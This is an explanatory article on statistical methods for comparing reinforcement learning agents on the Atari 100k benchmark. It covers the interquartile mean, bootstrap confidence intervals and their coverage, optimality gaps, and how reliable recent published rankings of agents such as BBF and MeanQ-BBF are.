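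Agarwal and colleagues' case study has the same weakness. They could not find public code for DER or OTR on Atari 100k, so they wrote their own versions. Their 100 runs per game are good evidence that their DER beats their OTR, but the original programs may rank differently. The new code may also explain part of the large gap between OTR's published and expected medians.

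## The interquartile mean and confidence intervals: how they work and where they fail

A median needs 50–100 runs per game to be reliable on Atari 100k, and a mean can depend mostly on one easy game. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise. It pools the normalized scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

Suppose researchers train an agent twice on each of four games:

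| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The mean is 2.075, although the agent never beats the reference human outside game D. The median is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5. To find the IQM, put all eight scores in order:

0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 5, 9

Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the IQM is their average, 0.625. If the score of 9 were 90, the mean would rise to 12.2, but the median and the IQM would stay the same.

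The IQM drops individual runs rather than whole games, so one run of a game can be dropped while another run of the same game counts. With 26 games and five runs each, about 65 of the 130 scores contribute to the IQM. An agent could score zero in nearly half of the games without lowering its median, but its IQM would fall sharply.

The IQM is also much less biased than the median with few runs. SPR's expected IQM changes by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs per game, compared with 0.05 for its expected median. But the two statistics measure different things, so comparing a new paper's IQM with an older paper's median is a mistake.

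### How the interval works

A stratified bootstrap interval estimates how much the IQM would vary if researchers repeated the whole experiment. It needs no new training:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the game has, at random and allowing repeats.
2. Compute the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

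"Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately within each game. In the example, one resample might contain 0.6 twice for game A, 0.1 and 0.5 for B, 0.4 twice for C, and 5 twice for D. Its IQM is 0.525. The IQMs of all possible resamples give a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.80, which is wide because there are only two runs per game.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage of these intervals using their 200 DER runs per game. They treated the IQM of all 200 runs as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that value. Coverage was good with about 10 or more runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

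Bootstrap intervals from a few runs are too narrow partly because resampling N runs reproduces, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance between runs. For a plain mean with roughly normal errors, this makes a three-run 95% interval about 18% too narrow and cuts its coverage to about 89%. Coverage is about 92% with five runs and 94% with ten. Adding games doesn't help, because the same shortfall occurs in every game.

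The procedure can also resample the games. In the example, a draw might include game D twice and leave out game C. With the original runs, that draw's IQM would be 2.775, far outside the first interval. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled games on the 200-million-frame benchmark, the intervals became much wider because scores vary widely between games.

The narrower interval estimates how the algorithm would score if researchers trained it again on the same games, while the wider one estimates how it would score on a different set of similar games. The narrower interval is enough for a ranking on Atari 100k, but a claim about sample efficiency in general needs something closer to the wider one. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because the 26 games are not a random sample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, May 2026) applied the method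 to AI agents that operate phone apps. Resampling only the repeated attempts gave 17% coverage, while also resampling the tasks and app settings gave 95%.

### Profiles, gaps and probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing a performance profile as well as an average. The profile is a curve that shows, for each score, the share of all runs that score above it. In the example, half of the runs score above 0.5.

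The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually the human score of 1. Runs above the target count as zero, so in the example the gap is (1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.425.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same game, averaged over the games. It doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so an algorithm that is 1% better everywhere looks as good as one that is 100% better everywhere.

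Some researchers now report all of these statistics, as *From Observations to Events* (2026) does for its agents on Atari 100k.

### What the IQM leaves out

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean to the IQM. They argue that anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a statistic that includes the worst results.

The omission matters on Atari 100k. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a 2023 agent with an unusually large neural network. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained it five times per game in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. In those runs, BBF averages less than 30% of the human level in Private Eye, Seaquest, Amidar, Alien, Hero and Ms. Pac-Man, so most of its runs on those games fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM drops. Doubling its scores in Seaquest and Amidar would therefore hardly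 change its IQM.

The optimality gap does include these games. *MINT* (2026) lists an IQM of 1.034 and an optimality gap of 0.339 for BBF, from 50 runs per game. The IQM alone suggests human-level play, but the average shortfall from human level is about a third. The gap only partly answers the objection, though. In Seaquest, BBF scores about 2% of the human level, and doubling that would reduce the gap by less than 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest averaging the lowest quarter of runs, which measures progress on the hardest games more directly.

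The IQM can also hide rare failures on easy tasks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found that a few DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff in Cliff World, a simple task. On a single task like that, the IQM drops the worst quarter of runs, which removes the failures a user needs to know about. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM for Atari, where some games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible. That seems right for ranking algorithms, but a high IQM is not evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

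### How many runs an interval needs

Jordan and colleagues also challenge the intervals. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic benchmark tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated smaller studies. When every task counted equally, the bootstrap intervals were unreliable below roughly 50–100 runs per task, although ten had seemed sufficient on Atari 100k.

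The two results are compatible. Jordan and colleagues used means, so rare extreme scores counted in full. They also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so they divided the allowed 5% error by 112, the number of algorithm–task pairs. Each end of an interval then depended on about the two most extreme of 10,000 resamples, and a few runs give very little information about such extremes. Their figure of 50–100 therefore doesn't apply directly to the IQM of a single algorithm on 26 games.

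Their stricter standard does suit rankings. If eight algorithms each have an independent interval with 95% coverage, all eight contain their true values only about 66% of the time. Jordan and colleagues found that identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task. They recommend relying less on rankings and more on controlled experiments that test why an algorithm works.

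Patterson and colleagues give a simpler example of why ten runs can be too few. In PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs do very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Resampling ten good runs cannot produce a bad one, so the bootstrap interval is too high and misses the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to fix this. A more cautious method gave intervals that contained the true mean with ten runs, but they were so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

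Confidence intervals based on few runs are somewhat more reliable for an average over many games than for a single game. If 5% of runs failed in every Atari 100k game, ten runs on each of the 26 games would include about 13 failures. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, reliable intervals for the aggregate score needed 5–10 runs per game, while those for a single game's average needed at least 20–30, and for many games even 30 weren't enough. The five-run intervals that *NASDAQ* reports for individual games are therefore probably too narrow.

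### The spread between single runs

A confidence interval for an average becomes narrower as researchers add runs, however much the runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that readers mistake these intervals for a measure of how consistent an algorithm is. They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of single runs.

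DQN and Rainbow were trained 100 times on each of five Atari games, for 50 million steps per run. The table gives scores over all of training, as a percentage of the range between each game's minimum and maximum score, averaged over the five games.

| | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.1 | 48.8 |
| Median | 23.2 | 56.7 |
| 95th percentile | 28.4 | 63.2 |
| Range from 5th to 95th | 17.4 | 14.3 |

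Rainbow is much better than DQN but only slightly more consistent, and an interval for the IQM would not show this. A performance profile wouldn't show it clearly either, because it mixes differences between runs with differences between games.

The objection is correct, but it concerns the spread across runs, which matters to someone who can train only one agent. A confidence interval helps someone who wants to know which algorithm is better on average. Almost any method would correctly rank Rainbow above DQN, since Rainbow's poor runs beat DQN's good ones, but recent Atari 100k agents are much closer together.

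### Recent results and the noise

Feigenbaum and colleagues reported one of the newest results in November 2026. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five copies of BBF's network and averages their estimates. The table compares it with other agents on Atari 100k.

| Agent | Runs per game | IQM | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 50 | 1.034 | *MINT* |
| EfficientZero | 3 | 1.020 | *MINT* |
| MeanQ-BBF | 5 | 0.96 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
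| BBF, fewer updates | 5 | 0.84 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| SPR | 5 | 0.43 | *NASDAQ* |
| NASDAQ | 5 | 0.42 | *NASDAQ* |

BBF appears twice because Feigenbaum and colleagues updated the network twice per step of play to save computation, while BBF does best with eight updates per step. They expect more updates to improve MeanQ-BBF too, but did not test this. With two updates, MeanQ-BBF has a lower IQM than BBF reached in 2023.

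*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a higher IQM for its own method than for BBF, which it lists at 1.045. Its summary table gives no confidence intervals. In the same table, BBF beats the reference human in only 12 of the 26 games.

*MHWA* (2026) reports an IQM of 0.884 from three runs on each of 14 Atari games, with a 95% interval from 0.736 to 1.031. Its agent learned from a fixed dataset, so the score does not belong in the table, but the interval gives an idea of how uncertain a three-run IQM can be. EfficientZero's IQM of 1.020 also comes from three runs, and it differs from BBF's by only 0.014. EfficientZero has the higher median, 1.116 against 0.883, so the order of the two depends on the statistic.

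MeanQ-BBF's lead of 0.12 over BBF is also uncertain. Feigenbaum and colleagues chart 95% intervals without printing the numbers, but they list standard deviations for each game. A rough calculation from these, treating the IQM as an average over the 13 games in the middle of the ranking, gives a margin of about ±0.1 for each agent and about ±0.15 for the difference. This suggests that five runs are not enough to establish the lead. The results for individual games don't establish it either. Feigenbaum and colleagues count 15 wins in 26 games, including Boxing, where the two printed averages are identical. If each game were a coin flip, 15 or more wins would occur 28% of the time.

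Their other comparison is more convincing. Simply enlarging BBF's network to about the same total size as MeanQ-BBF gave an IQM of 0.72, which is 0.24 below MeanQ-BBF. The enlarged network also used more computation, about 14 times as many GPU hours as BBF, compared with about 8 times for MeanQ-BBF.

The score rose from 0.43 with SPR to 1.034 with BBF. That gain of about 0.6 is four times the rough margin of error for a difference between two five-run results. Differences in code could explain some of the gain, but are unlikely to explain most of it. BBF combines SPR's prediction method with a larger network, more updates per step and several other changes, so the gain has more than one source, and some of it came from using more computation on the same two hours of play.

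Among the weaker agents, the choice of average matters more than the published differences. NASDAQ and SPR have nearly the same IQM, but NASDAQ has a much higher mean, at 0.93 against 0.65.

### Estimates of the long-run trend

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimates how fast sample efficiency was improving. Dorner fixed a target, such as DQN's median human-normalized score over 57 games, and used published training curves to find how many frames each later algorithm needed to reach it. He then fitted an exponential curve to the best result at each publication date to estimate how long sample efficiency took to double.

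| Target score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

To keep the results comparable, Dorner used only papers that reported the median over the 57 games and started test episodes in the same way. The papers often left other rules unclear. Their training curves also rarely reached the best scores they reported, and the shortfall was especially large for DQN. Since DQN is the starting point, this could make later progress look faster than it was.

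Dorner's main analysis does not correct for the number of runs. It records when a curve first reaches the target, which a lucky fluctuation can bring forward. It then keeps the best result so far, so one lucky curve can hold the record for years. Dorner reduced the influence of outliers by including every publication date in the fit, even when the record had not changed, but this does not remove the bias towards lucky results.

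Errors of this kind could change the estimated rate considerably. Over three and a half years, a doubling time of 11 months means a 14-fold improvement. If the published curves made DQN look half as efficient as it was, the true improvement would be sevenfold and the doubling time 15 months. The errors would have to be much larger to explain the whole trend.

Retuning Rainbow for scarce data made it more than ten times as sample-efficient, so part of the measured trend may reflect growing interest in sample efficiency rather than better algorithms. Dorner also found no improvement on the full 57-game benchmark in 2020, the last year the study covers.
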